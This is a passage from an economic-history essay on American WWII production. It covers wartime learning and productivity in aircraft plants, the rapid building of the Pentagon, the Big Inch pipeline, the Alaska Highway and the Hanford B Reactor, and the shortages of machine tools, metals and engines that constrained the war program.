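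Mishina avoided the aggregation problem by studying one plant, Boeing's in Seattle, and taking its capital into account. He rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings because productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, even though the plant was still building B-17s. If practice alone had reduced the hours per plane, they should have kept falling, though more slowly. But a plant winding down loses people and has less reason to improve, which could hide the effect of practice.

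Lafond and colleagues use Ford's armored-car plant as an example of a factory with different results. Monthly output of one model peaked at 400 in September 1943, dropped sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered, but labor hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Mishina's finding does not hold across their wider set of products.

Ilzetzki raises a more basic objection to learning curves. Officials preferred to buy from plants that they expected to deliver, so a plant may have built many aircraft because it was already productive. The monthly aircraft reports support this, since the production lines that had built the most by May 1945 were already more productive sixteen months earlier. A standard learning-curve calculation would attribute this earlier advantage to experience.

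To get around the problem, Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He divided aircraft into six types: bombers, fighters, trainers, transports, communications aircraft and other specialized aircraft. He predicted demand for each production line from the national output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants. Economists call such a predictor an *instrument*.

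Military events caused many of the shifts between aircraft types. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to attack Schweinfurt in Germany. The loss strengthened the case for fighter escorts, and therefore for more fighters. Any resulting increase in a fighter plant's orders did not come from gains in the plant's efficiency.

In a 2024 article, Ilzetzki measured total factor productivity, using floor space to represent capital and adjusting it for the number of shifts worked. He reports that plants became more productive when demand rose, and that the gains were concentrated in plants short of capacity. According to the appendix, a 1 percent rise in demand increased productivity by 0.50 percent twelve months later.

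The estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence range runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percent, and earlier versions gave lower figures: 0.2 percent in Ilzetzki's July 2021 slides and about a third of a percent in the 2023 draft. Without the instrument, the published article's calculation shows almost no effect. Ilzetzki suggests this may be because officials also steered orders toward places with spare workers, where plants may have been less productive. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the finding depend on how well the instrument works.

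The instrument would give a misleading estimate if bomber plants improved by copying one another rather than because they received more orders. Ilzetzki therefore controlled for productivity growth on other lines making the same type of aircraft, and the estimated effect remained positive. Controlling for equipment spending left the estimate at 0.55 percent, and controlling for cumulative output reduced it only to 0.44 percent. Neither new machines nor past production, at least as he measured them, explains the effect.

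A plant could also look more productive by leaving work to the modification centers, but Ilzetzki found almost no relationship between employment at the centers and productivity at the plants they served.

### Why might a crowded plant improve more?

Ilzetzki calls his explanation "learning by necessity". A plant that receives more orders can run its existing lines for longer, or it can bear the cost of introducing better methods. Adding hours becomes increasingly expensive, partly because overtime usually paid 50 percent extra. A plant already running long hours therefore saves more by changing its methods than a plant with plenty of idle time, which can meet a new order cheaply without changing anything.

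To test this, Ilzetzki compared the hours each plant worked with the hours it would have worked if it had run day and night with a full first shift's staff. The median plant reached 52 percent of that maximum at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in peacetime. He then split the plants into two groups by how intensively they were working early in the war. A 1 percent rise in demand increased productivity by 0.27 percent in the less busy group and by 0.50 percent in the busier one.

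The less busy plants thus improved too, and the evidence for a gap between the groups is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. In January 1943 the busier plants were on average more than eleven years old, and the others between five and six, so the gap could reflect age rather than workload, for example if older plants had more experienced managers. Ilzetzki also ran a version that allowed for age, but the instrument then predicted demand only weakly, so the result cannot show whether age explains the gap. When he used each plant's changing workload instead of its workload early in the war, the estimate became too imprecise to show whether busier plants gained more.

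Evidence on what managers did strengthens the explanation. Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers, business magazines and company reports for new production methods. One report, from October 1941, described a conveyor line at the Glenn L. Martin factories in Baltimore that had halved the labor in some subassemblies. By the end of the war, nearly half of the aircraft plants had reported such changes, with an average of three each. Among the busier plants, those that had built more aircraft adopted more new methods a year later, but the less busy plants showed no such pattern. This suggests that experience in building aircraft led to new methods mainly where capacity was tight.

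Managers also tried to reduce absence, which rose at the median plant from about 5 percent of working hours at the start of 1943 to about 7 percent by the end of the year. Once applicants ran out, plants could no longer hire extra people to cover for absent workers and had to deal with absence itself. Companies sent nurses to visit absent workers, paid for child care and ran prize draws for perfect attendance. By 1945 absence was back to 5 percent. The drop may have helped output more than productivity, because the productivity figures count only hours worked.

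In 1943, as productivity surged, the median plant ran its facilities less intensively than it had the year before. Longer hours on the same lines therefore cannot fully explain the gains, and better methods seem to have reduced the need for long hours.

### Separating experience from the passage of time

Productivity can also improve for reasons unrelated to how many units a plant has built, such as when techniques spread from other industries. In peacetime it is hard to separate such general progress from experience. If the total number of units a firm has ever built doubles every year, a 20 percent fall in cost with each doubling and a 20 percent fall each year predict the same costs. Lower costs also lead customers to buy more, so experience may grow because costs fell.

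Lafond and colleagues used the war to get around both difficulties. Total demand depended much more on the armed forces' needs than on prices. Output of many weapons rose sharply, leveled off and then fell, so experience did not build up at a steady rate over time. When production of an armored car slows, its maker gains little experience each month, but general progress can continue. How fast costs fall in those months helps to show whether experience or general progress matters more.

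The researchers assembled three sets of data. One has 152 monthly series of labor productivity for ships, aircraft and Ford vehicles, including figures from Searle and Alchian. Another covers the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products. The third has price indices for ten categories of contracts.

They also had to estimate how many units each firm had built before the records began, because a learning curve depends on proportional growth in cumulative output. If a firm has already made 1,000 trucks, ten more add only 1 percent to its experience. If the count starts at zero, the same ten trucks appear to be the firm's first, where the curve is steepest.

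Lafond and colleagues found that experience and a time trend contributed about equally to the average fall in cost, whereas Rapping had found no significant effect of time at the Liberty yards. The results may differ because Lafond and colleagues covered many more products, and they stress that the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

Lafond and colleagues use experience to stand for anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, which could include research or new machines. If many plants received equipment in the same months, some of its effect could appear in the time trend instead. The equal split therefore does not mean that practice caused half of the savings and equipment the other half. Two of the three datasets are also in dollars, which are less reliable for these years than the monthly labor figures.

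Ilzetzki's objection partly applies here, because the war determined how many weapons the country needed but officials still chose which plants would make them. Lafond and colleagues accept that cost may have influenced the choice between types of equipment. They argue that cost mattered less than usual because capacity was so stretched that producers who learned quickly had little room for extra contracts.

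### How fast could each kind of gain arrive?

If savings come from experience, a plant has to build units before it can improve. When labor hours per aircraft fall 20 percent each time total output doubles, cutting them in half requires total output to grow about 8.6 times. A plant that has built 100 aircraft must build another 760, which takes about 15 months at 50 a month and less than eight months at 100 a month.

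A government that needs aircraft quickly can order from several plants at once, but each plant then gains experience more slowly. Suppose it needs 800 bombers, and the first at any plant takes 100,000 hours. By the end of the order, a single plant would need about 11,600 hours per bomber. Eight plants that built 100 each, without learning from one another, would still need about 22,700 hours per bomber. Splitting the order might complete it much sooner, but it would take more labor. Plants can reduce the extra labor by sharing drawings and improvements, as Boeing's joint committee with Vega and Douglas did for the B-17.

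Equipment can speed up production only after it has been made and installed. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft-plant buildings was most closely correlated with the floor space in use about nine months later. Money approved in January was therefore unlikely to help much before autumn, however many aircraft the plant built in the meantime. Once the equipment is in place, it can help with the next unit. A new yard that opens with large cranes does not have to repeat the slow first year of a yard that had to wait for them.

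Plants can improve under pressure without a long production run or a new building, though some new methods require machinery. Managers can look for improvements deliberately, and in Ilzetzki's data the gains appeared within a year. The wartime plants had an advantage in finding improvements because carmakers had used mass production for decades and could lend them methods and managers. A plant that already uses the best known methods would probably gain less from the same pressure.

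These gains shorten the wait for a plant's first unit only if the plant can use another plant's experience or equipment. They reduce labor hours, which shortens build time unless managers cut the crew on each unit in proportion.

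## How were the Pentagon, the Big Inch pipeline and the Alaska Highway built so fast?

A shipyard could apply what it learned on one Liberty ship to the next, but the Army built only one Pentagon and one highway to Alaska. The Big Inch, an oil pipeline from Texas to the East Coast, was also a single project, although its crews joined lengths of pipe some 165,000 times and could improve with practice. All three came into use within about nine months of approval, but reaching full service took roughly twice as long.

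| | Pentagon | Big Inch | Alaska Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | July 1941 | July 1940 | Before the war |
| Approved | August 1941 | June 1942 (to Illinois), October 1942 (to the coast) | February 1942 |
| Work began | September 11, 1941 | August 3, 1942 | March 8 or 9, 1942 |
| First use | April 30, 1942 | February 13, 1943 | November 20, 1942 |
| Official completion | January 15, 1943 | July 19, 1943 | November 20, 1942 |
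| Full service | January 1943 | Expected about November 1943 | Good gravel road planned for 1943 |
| Workers | About 15,000 at peak | Over 16,000 | About 16,000 |

### The Pentagon

On Thursday, July 17, 1941, Brigadier General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army construction, ordered plans for what became the Pentagon, a headquarters that would hold 40,000 people. He wanted the plans by nine on Monday morning. The War Department approved the design by Tuesday, and crews broke ground on September 11, eight weeks after the order.

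Somervell saved some of that time by acting before he had permission. He chose the contractors before either house of Congress had voted for the building. In late August President Roosevelt moved the site and told him to halve the capacity to 20,000 people, but Somervell kept about four-fifths of the planned floor space. When he presented the result to Roosevelt on October 10, a thousand men were at work and hundreds of concrete piles were in the ground, and Roosevelt accepted it. Somervell also had an experienced organization. ENR's *Construction of the Pentagon Was an Unprecedented Effort* notes that he had finished 50 major Army camps since December 1940.

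Architects usually start on a large building many months before the contractor. The Pentagon's architects began full-scale design five weeks before groundbreaking, and Ghosts of DC's *When Was the Pentagon Built?* (2026) describes them sending out new drawings while the pile drivers worked. Drawings were still the main bottleneck. The architect in charge of specifications called his group the "historical records" section, because builders had often installed some other material by the time he specified one. Defense Media Network reports that designers planning a renovation decades later found that many parts of the building had no original drawings.

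Work on the Pentagon went slowly at first. By December 1, 1941, 4,000 men in three shifts had completed little more than 1 percent of the building per month. At that rate they would have needed eight more years. After the attack on Pearl Harbor the contractors added more than 10,000 workers, and by the end of August 1942 the building was 80 percent complete. The pace had risen to 8 to 9 percent a month, more than seven times the earlier rate, while the workforce had less than quadrupled. Extra labor therefore explains only part of the acceleration. The architects had finished the basic drawings in October, and as more of the 41,492 foundation piles went in, more crews had foundations to build on.

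The Pentagon's designers avoided some waits for scarce materials by using concrete. Concrete walls saved about 38,000 tons of steel, and long ramps replaced most elevators. Barges brought sand and gravel from the riverbed beside the site to a plant that could mix 3,000 cubic yards of concrete a day. The building needed about 435,000 cubic yards, or 145 days' output at full capacity, so the plant's capacity did not determine the 16-month build time. Asbestos ducts, another substitute for steel, caused trouble many years later.

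The Army also moved in early. Crews finished the Pentagon one side at a time, and the first 300 employees arrived less than eight months after groundbreaking. By late December 1942, the building had 22,000 employees. Everything except the fifth floor was complete on November 15. The Army had decided only in July to extend that floor across the whole building, which meant tearing off some of the finished roof.

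The final bill, including roads and other surrounding works, was about $85 million, far above Somervell's first estimate of $35 million. Most of the overrun on the building itself came from making it larger. In October 1941 he forecast about $33 million for 4 million square feet, or roughly $8 a square foot. The War Department later put the building alone at $49.7 million for 6.24 million square feet, also about $8 a square foot. Including the heating plant, parking and access roads raises that to about $10. In April 1942 the Army estimated that faster construction accounted for only $2.5 million of a $14.25 million increase. The Army may have kept that figure low because it had critics in Congress to answer, but the building did end up about 56% larger than the October forecast.

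In the early months of the Pentagon's construction, the accident rate was four times the average for Army construction, and eight workers had died by the end of August 1942. According to Ghosts of DC, the Army also cleared Queen City, a Black neighborhood with 903 residents in 1940, to make way for access roads. The neighborhood was gone by April 17, 1942, and the families scattered.

An official account, *Construction to Completion (1943)*, estimates that a building like the Pentagon would normally have taken four years to design and build. Some private builders had worked much faster in peacetime. The Empire State Building, which opened in 1931 and has about a third of the Pentagon's floor space, took six months to design and less than 15 to build. That is 21 months at most, compared with 18 for the Pentagon from Somervell's order to completion. The Pentagon was bigger, but it was also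 low and wide, so crews could work on several sections at once, while each floor of a tower has to be built after the one below. The four-year estimate probably reflects how public construction was usually run rather than any physical minimum.

### The Big Inch

Before the war, tankers carried nearly all of the East Coast's oil from Texas. In July 1940 Interior Secretary Harold Ickes warned Roosevelt that a pipeline might not be economically sound but could be "absolutely necessary" in an emergency. The government released steel for the first half nearly 23 months later, on June 10, 1942. By then German submarines had sunk 46 tankers in about three months, according to *The Big Inch and Little Big Inch Pipelines* (2000), a history by Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation, which later bought the line. Oil reached Philadelphia's refineries in August 1943, 14 months after the steel decision,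 which is less time than passed between Ickes's warning and that decision.

The comparison overstates the avoidable delay, because in 1940 nobody had designed the pipeline and tankers were cheaper. The oil companies had a preliminary design by September 1941, when the government refused them the steel, so the refusal delayed the pipeline by about nine months. UVA Today's *Pipelines Are Controversial Now* reports that the companies' own executives still argued in the spring of 1942 that a pipeline would double the cost of shipping oil from Texas to New York, for which they paid 16 cents a barrel. The eastern half had to wait until October 1942, after what Time described as 16 months of "figuring, warning, prodding" by Ickes.

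A higher priority would have ended the pipeline's wait for steel, but only by taking steel from shipyards and tank factories. The delay was therefore organizational for the pipeline but not for the war program as a whole.

Once the steel was available, the builders moved quickly. Two managers wrote the specifications in a hotel room in Little Rock, Arkansas, and contractors went into the field before signing contracts. The first order for pipe went out on July 2, mills were rolling it by July 10, and crews began laying it on August 3.

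The Big Inch's builders divided most of the 530 miles from Longview, Texas, to Norris City, Illinois, into eight sections, each with its own crew of 350 to 400 men. Another 18 crews handled the river crossings. In ideal weather one crew could lay one or two miles a day, so a single crew would have needed between nine and seventeen months. Working in parallel, the crews finished in five and a half months. They had laid 435 miles by some point in November, but the last weld had to wait for the Mississippi crossing, which more crews elsewhere on the route could not have sped up. In late December, two days before that crossing was due to be finished, a flood tore away about 600 feet of pipe there. Crews completed the replacement on January 20, 1943.

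The government approved the eastern half of the Big Inch while the mills were still rolling pipe for the first half, so they did not have to stop and retool. By February 1943 one manufacturer was making a record 5.8 miles of pipe a day.

Oil reached Illinois on February 13, but at only 60,000 barrels a day, a fifth of the line's planned capacity, because the pumps were late. Crews had started the pumping stations three months after starting the pipe because land was hard to acquire. Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation also blames the time needed to design pumps and valves and the low priority officials gave making them. With no steel for new storage tanks, workers took apart old ones as far away as Wyoming and reassembled them along the line. When the last pumps on this leg started in April, too little crude oil was reaching Longview to fill the pipe.

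In October 1942 officials expected to complete the eastern half of the Big Inch the following June, according to the Evening Post's *Extension of U.S. Pipeline* (1942). Crews made the ceremonial final weld on July 19, 1943, a few weeks late. But the pipeline delivered no oil to refineries around Linden, New Jersey, until October 11, and the builders did not expect it to carry the full 300,000 barrels a day until they finished the last pumping stations in about November. At the July ceremony they announced a cost of $75 million, against an estimate of $95 million. Some stations were still unfinished, so the final cost may have been higher.

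A peacetime pipeline of similar length to the Texas–Illinois leg took much longer. Builders started the Kirkuk–Baniyas line, 554 miles of 30-inch pipe across Iraq and Syria, in November 1950. Reported opening dates range from April to November 1952, so it took 17 to 24 months. The wartime leg delivered its first oil in a little over six months. Wartime urgency cannot account for the whole difference, because the later pipe was wider and its builders worked far from the mills that made it.

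After the Big Inch opened, a flood broke the line at its Arkansas River crossing, and trapped crude oil seeped to the surface along the bank, as photographs in the Truman Library's *Pipelines* show. The river had cut away hundreds of feet of its bank, so a line built more slowly might have broken there too.

### The Alaska Highway

The Army wanted a land route to Alaska in case Japan cut the sea route. After the government approved one in February 1942, the Corps of Engineers outlined a plan in 48 hours, according to HistoryNet. Two regiments would start from the southern end, near Dawson Creek in British Columbia. Two more would start from Whitehorse, near the middle, and work in opposite directions, while civilian contractors built southeast from Alaska. About 10,000 troops and 6,000 civilians worked on the road, according to Alaska Highway Archives' *Operation Alaska Highway*.

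Building the Alaska Highway from several points at once saved years. The Milepost's *History of the Alaska Highway* dates the start to March 9, and the crews met on October 25, about 230 days later. If five parties had shared the 1,543 miles equally, each would have built a little over 300 miles. At that pace, a single party would have needed more than three years, even if it could have worked through every winter.

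Adding soldiers could not remove the limits set by the season and the ground. The troops had to finish between the spring thaw and the autumn freeze. In winter, steel bulldozer blades became so brittle that they cracked against rock or frozen ground, and drivers left their engines running for fear they would not restart.

In summer the difficulty was mud. Road builders normally scrape away trees and topsoil to reach a firm base. Defense Media Network's *The biggest and hardest job since the Panama Canal* describes how Brigadier General William Hoge, who commanded the project, had to abandon this method. Much of the route crossed permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. Scraping off the plants that insulate it lets the summer sun melt it. Other stretches crossed muskeg, a bog too soft for heavy vehicles, so the crews laid logs and brush over more than 100 miles of it to support the road.

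Troops had completed 837 miles of the Alaska Highway by September, according to the U.S. Army's *The Alaskan-Canadian Highway*, so they built the other 700 in at most eight weeks. By then the Army had added regiments to the original four and the troops knew the ground better, but the mileage figures don't show how much each of these sped up the work.

Three of the regiments were Black. The Army's commander in Alaska objected to having Black soldiers there because they might have children with local people, and the Army kept the Black troops far from any settlement. A National Park Service photograph from October 25 shows Corporal Refines Sims Jr. of the 97th Engineers, a Black regiment, shaking hands with a white soldier of the 18th where their bulldozers met at Beaver Creek, near the Alaskan border.

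The opening ceremony on November 20 marked the end of the first of two planned stages. *Builders and Fighters*, an Army engineer history, explains that the Army's engineers would cut a rough "pioneer" road, which civilian contractors would then upgrade into a permanent highway. The orders required only that the pioneer road be good enough to supply the troops working on it. The engineers had little time for design, careful choice of route, bridges or culverts, according to *Construction Begins*. The full highway needed 133 bridges and thousands of culverts.

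Early in 1943 the Army lowered its aim for the second stage as well, from a high-standard permanent road to a good gravel road by the end of that year. The build time to that target was almost 22 months instead of eight. The early opening still had some value, because contractors could use the rough road to bring in machines and supplies for the better one.

Early cost estimates could not have been reliable, because the planners knew little about the route and revised the project several times during construction. The haste also damaged the land. The encyclopedia entry *Alaska Highway* suggests the project could be considered "an unmitigated environmental debacle", partly because the engineers had almost no experience with permafrost.

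### The B Reactor, a new technology

The B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, took about as long to build as the Pentagon, although nobody had built a reactor of its kind before. Construction began on June 7, 1943, and the reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on September 26, 1944, according to ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*. Physicists had produced the first such reaction only in December 1942.

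DuPont, the chemical company that built the B Reactor at Hanford, overlapped research, design and construction even more than the makers of the B-29 did. *Manhattan District* (1946), the project's official history, dates design work on the whole Hanford plant from February 1943 to March 1945, so engineers were still completing drawings after the reactor had started. A pilot reactor in Tennessee began making plutonium in November 1943, five months after construction started at Hanford. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* notes that the pilot could not test the full-size cooling system, because it was cooled by air and the B Reactor by water.

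The design contained a serious mistake. Soon after startup the reaction died away because the reactor was producing xenon-135, which absorbs the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The reactor could not keep running with only the 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel in the original specifications. But *The Manhattan Project* recounts that DuPont had built in another 504, despite some scientists' complaints that it was being too cautious. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* gives most of the credit to George Graves, a DuPont engineer.

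Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* explains that adding a third to a plant's capacity was normal practice in chemical engineering. Output became steady once crews had filled around 1,950 tubes, which left only about 50 to spare. Without the extra tubes the reactor would have been inoperable, and its ten-foot shielding would have made it very hard to enlarge. Workers removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944. DuPont had built the means of repair into the reactor, whereas the B-29's makers had to send mechanics to rebuild finished bombers in Kansas.

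The people who lived on the Hanford site had to leave. Nuclear Museum puts its area at nearly 500,000 acres.

### Where the time savings came from

| Saving | Pentagon | Big Inch | Alaska Highway | B Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waived procedures | Contractors chosen before Congress voted | Work began before contracts were signed | Outline plan in 48 hours | No water-cooled pilot plant |
| Priority access | Less needed, because concrete replaced steel | Vital for pipe, too low for pumps | Army regiments | Army acquired a huge site |
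| Parallel work | Design and construction together | Eight main crews and 18 river crews | Several starting points | Research, design and construction together |
| Lower standard | Plain finish, few elevators | Secondhand tanks | Rough road first | None: builders added capacity |
| Labor | Workforce more than tripled | Over 16,000 workers | Seven-day weeks | Shared with the rest of Hanford |

Parallel work saved time on all four projects. With enough crews, a good manager could repeat it elsewhere without taking resources from other projects. It suited the pipeline and the highway best because crews many miles apart do not get in each other's way. At the Pentagon and Hanford, the time savings came mainly from overlapping design with construction, which risks having to redo finished work.

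Waiving procedures mattered most before construction began. At the Pentagon it probably saved months of design and approvals, if the four-year norm is a fair guide. The Big Inch's builders had already waited nine months for steel, and starting without signed contracts saved them perhaps weeks.

Lowering the standard saved the most time on the Alaska Highway, but much of that saving was temporary because contractors had to do the skipped work in 1943. The Pentagon's ramps saved time permanently, since the building worked well without more elevators.

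Large workforces helped only where there was work ready for them. The 4,000 men at the Pentagon in the autumn of 1941 made little progress while they were short of drawings, and pipelayers in Illinois could not prevent delays at the Mississippi. Priority for materials also had limited effect. The Big Inch got its pipe within weeks, but the line carried a fifth of its planned flow until the pumps arrived.

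## Which materials and machines held back the whole program?

Late inputs held up the whole American war program, much as late pumps held up the Big Inch. As shipyards and aircraft plants assembled faster, they used up steel plate, aluminum and engines faster, and the delay moved from assembly to mills, mines and toolmakers. In 1940 the loudest complaints were about machine tools. Raw metals became the main worry in 1942, and components such as engines in 1943. By 1944, according to the War Production Board, labor was the only really tight resource.

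### Machine tools

A machine tool is a fixed, powered machine that shapes metal by cutting chips from it, such as a lathe, grinder or milling machine. Factories need them to make engines, guns and gears, and toolmakers need them to make more machine tools. A country short of lathes therefore has to use some of its lathes to build more, and those lathes cannot make gun barrels in the meantime.

The machine-tool industry was badly placed to grow. It had about 200 firms, and Time considered none of them big and at most 25 of them streamlined. In February 1940 Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the largest, had a backlog of only $9 million, which it called the biggest in its history. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reports that most toolmakers resisted pressure to expand and wanted to ration their customers instead. This was probably for commercial reasons, since a lathe lasts for many years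 and a rush of orders can mean few orders later. The early shortage was therefore partly organizational, because owners chose not to add capacity.

Output then rose quickly. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* puts deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941, while the workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000. Rosenblatt, drawing on Donald Nelson's memoir, writes that Roosevelt called for toolmaking around the clock in April 1941, but a shortage of skilled craftsmen made this hard to arrange. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives a slightly lower figure for 1941, $775 million, and a forecast of $1.5 billion for 1942, equal to ten normal years' work. The forecast was still a quarter less than the $2 billion the Board had requested.

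In December 1942 the Board announced that output was fifteen times the 1939 level, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), but the dollar figures imply that it was about seven times that level. The Board also reported unfilled orders of over $1 billion, or nine months' work, which implies output of somewhat more than $110 million a month.

New tools took a long time to affect the fighting. *Tooling up for 44-54?* points out that most weapons in use in 1942 were about six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. By the same reckoning, tools made in 1942 would produce weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944.

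Officials therefore also tried to get more out of existing tools. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) shows how they did this in March 1942. The Army and Navy Munitions Board divided new tools among the services by quota. Nelson told buyers to favor firms that needed the least new equipment, and to give simple items to smaller firms so that the best-equipped ones were free for harder work. Fred Searls, a committee member, argued that the government should pay higher prices for parts made slowly on old lathes, which took more labor, if this avoided installing new automatic machines.

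Running more shifts had a similar effect. One lathe running three shifts can do the work of three lathes running one shift each, if the plant can find the operators. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) compared the machines installed in American and German metalworking. They found that American output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944 and that this growth was "capital-saving", meaning it relied less on additional machinery than German growth did. Either longer running hours or better methods would produce this result.

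At the end of 1942, machine-tool makers had nine months of orders waiting, yet Ilzetzki estimates that the median aircraft plant was using only about half of its round-the-clock capacity. Some plants could not staff a night shift. Others may have been short of one type of machine, such as gear cutters, in which case running their lathes at night would not have raised output.

The shortage faded at different times for different tools. In October 1942 planners still listed machine tools among the limits on aircraft output for 1943. By July 1944 the Board was letting toolmakers accept orders for civilian production that had no priority rating.

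### Metals and engines

In 1939 a panel of businessmen advised Roosevelt that the country did not need more steel or aluminum capacity to fight a war. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that he shelved the panel's report, though for other reasons. The Board's figures show how differently the supply of each material responded once the government wanted more.

| Output | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
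| Steel ingots, million tons | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Refined copper, thousand tons | 1,296 | 1,402 | 1,402 | 1,313 |
| Aluminum ingots, million pounds | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
| Synthetic rubber, thousand long tons | 8 | 22 | 232 | 753 |

Aluminum output nearly tripled in two years. Alcoa, the main producer, drew criticism for expanding too slowly before the war, but it built new plants once the government offered contracts that promised substantial profits at little risk. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Elsewhere in its report, the Board puts peak production, in 1943, at 1.8 billion pounds. This is less than in the table, perhaps because the table includes recycled metal. Even the lower figure implies that aluminum used about 8 percent of the country's electricity that year.

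In October 1942 the Board was short of aluminum ingots and also lacked the equipment to turn them into forgings and extrusions, the shaped pieces that aircraft plants needed. A year later the metal shortage had become a surplus, and in 1944 the industry shut down about half of its ingot capacity.

The timing is clearest for magnesium, which went into incendiary bombs. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials planned to raise output to 49 million pounds a month during 1943. Output peaked at 42 million in January 1944, 25 months after the decision. This buildup was somewhat slow but not exceptionally so. The large plants that opened in late 1943 and early 1944 had been under contract for one to two years. By the time output peaked, the need for incendiary bombs was starting to fall, and the Board later scheduled only 7.5 million pounds a month for 1945.

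Steel output grew by only 8 percent between 1941 and 1944, because the country already had a huge industry. The shortage was mostly in plate, the thick flat steel that ships and tanks need. In July 1942 a lack of plate, valves, turbines and engines forced a cut in the shipbuilding program. According to a history by Albion Alumni, the Board told each mill what plate to roll each month, and supply and demand came into balance in the spring of 1943. The same history attributes about 9.3 million tons of new ingot capacity to the war program. Some of this capacity came too late to matter, and the Board decided not to start up several new steel facilities that builders had completed by the beginning of 1944.

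Copper production hardly responded to mobilization. Mines produced more than a million tons a year in 1942 and 1943 but could not sustain that rate. CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* attributes this to the loss of skilled workers and shortages of machinery and ore that was ready to mine. The government paid mines extra for output above a quota, which made poor ore worth mining, but by 1944 these payments were only helping to hold production steady. Imports and scrap, including fired cartridge cases, made up much of the supply. Copper became easier to get from late 1943 mainly because the armed services wanted fewer small-arms cartridges.

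Ship engines became a bigger constraint after the steel shortage eased. A ship's turbine needs large forgings, stainless steel blades and precisely cut gears. American plants built 1,636 ship turbines in 1944, with 9 percent more total horsepower than the year before. That year the Maritime Commission turned to faster ships. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite the commission's historian, Frederic Lane, as saying that propulsion machinery and skill then limited output more than steel did.

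Crankshafts were the scarce part for smaller engines in early 1944. Forges could make enough of them, but there were too few machine tools to finish them. The shortage eased when cuts in the aircraft program freed some of those tools. Engine makers also met their targets partly by neglecting spare parts. At the end of 1944, fifteen companies had $187 million in unfilled orders for marine diesel parts, so the number of finished engines overstates how well the industry was keeping up with demand.

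### The feasibility dispute

Each service worked out what it wanted without knowing whether the economy could supply the total. To find out, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the Board, estimated the largest possible national output from how many more people could take jobs and how much they would produce. After subtracting what civilians had to have, they could compare the remainder with the military's plans. In *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, Edelstein (2001) describes the dispute that followed as leading to a key decision on how large those forces would be.

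In February 1942 an analysis of this kind put the country's capacity for munitions and war construction at $40 billion in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. The schedule for 1942 already stood at $47 billion, and Nelson decided to try for that higher figure anyway. The demands also shifted. In September 1941 the Army wanted 2.8 million pounds of TNT a day, and six months later some estimates ran to 10 million.

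Nathan explained to his committee in March why setting a goal too high was harmful. Suppose the Army wants 1,200 guns by December and factories have made only 200 by the end of June. To reach the goal, they need enough capacity to make 167 a month. If the Army then needs only 100 a month, two-fifths of that capacity stands idle, and the steel and lathes that went into it could have made other weapons. High goals could also produce unusable weapons. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

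Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* calls Nathan "an all-out expansionist" who had helped get the Victory Program adopted. When he and Kuznets sent their findings to the military in September 1942, General Somervell, who now ran Army supply, was furious and answered that the report should be hidden from thoughtful men. That remark gave a later history its title. The Hoover Institution's review of that book, *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, lists Undersecretary of War Patterson and the Navy's head of procurement on Somervell's side.

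In October Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country could produce about $75 billion of munitions, war construction and new plant in 1943. The services wanted $92 billion, and work left over from 1942 raised the total to $97 billion. He proposed to protect the President's priorities, which were aircraft, merchant ships, escort ships and supplies for Russia, along with rubber and aluminum plants. The services would choose which other deliveries to postpone until 1944. Nathan's committee had already suggested cutting new construction and the ground army, whose troops and equipment would need ships that did not exist.

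The military gave way after about two weeks of argument and accepted that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production". This wording still allowed goals to be a little higher than output, presumably to keep producers under pressure.

Actual output in 1943 was $79.8 billion at that year's costs, so the October estimate was about 6 percent too low and the $97 billion program was more than 20 percent too high. The February estimate was less accurate than October's, at 10 percent too low for 1942 and 7 percent too low for 1943. Munitions and war construction came to $44.3 billion in the first year and $64.8 billion in the second. If the February estimate was also meant to cover new plant, as the schedule it was compared with did, it was too low by much more, because the totals including plant were $66.1 billion and $79.8 billion.

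The planners could also be too optimistic. In October 1942 they thought existing and planned facilities could produce up to 112,000 aircraft in 1943, but the industry delivered about 86,000. Some of the gap came from a shift to larger aircraft, which the committee had already cited as a reason to set the goal by weight.

### From priority ratings to fixed quantities

Even with a lower total, officials still had to decide who got the steel, and priority ratings could not settle this once most orders carried the top one. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of plate and has top-rated orders for 130 tons. The mill cannot tell from the ratings which 30 tons to leave out. In November 1941 officials split the top rating, A-1, into ten grades, and they later added still higher ones, but each new grade helped only until too many orders carried it.

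The Board next tried the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks to Washington, where officials decided how much material each of them could buy. The Board had too few staff and too little time to make so many separate decisions. Time magazine blamed the plan's failure on its own red tape.

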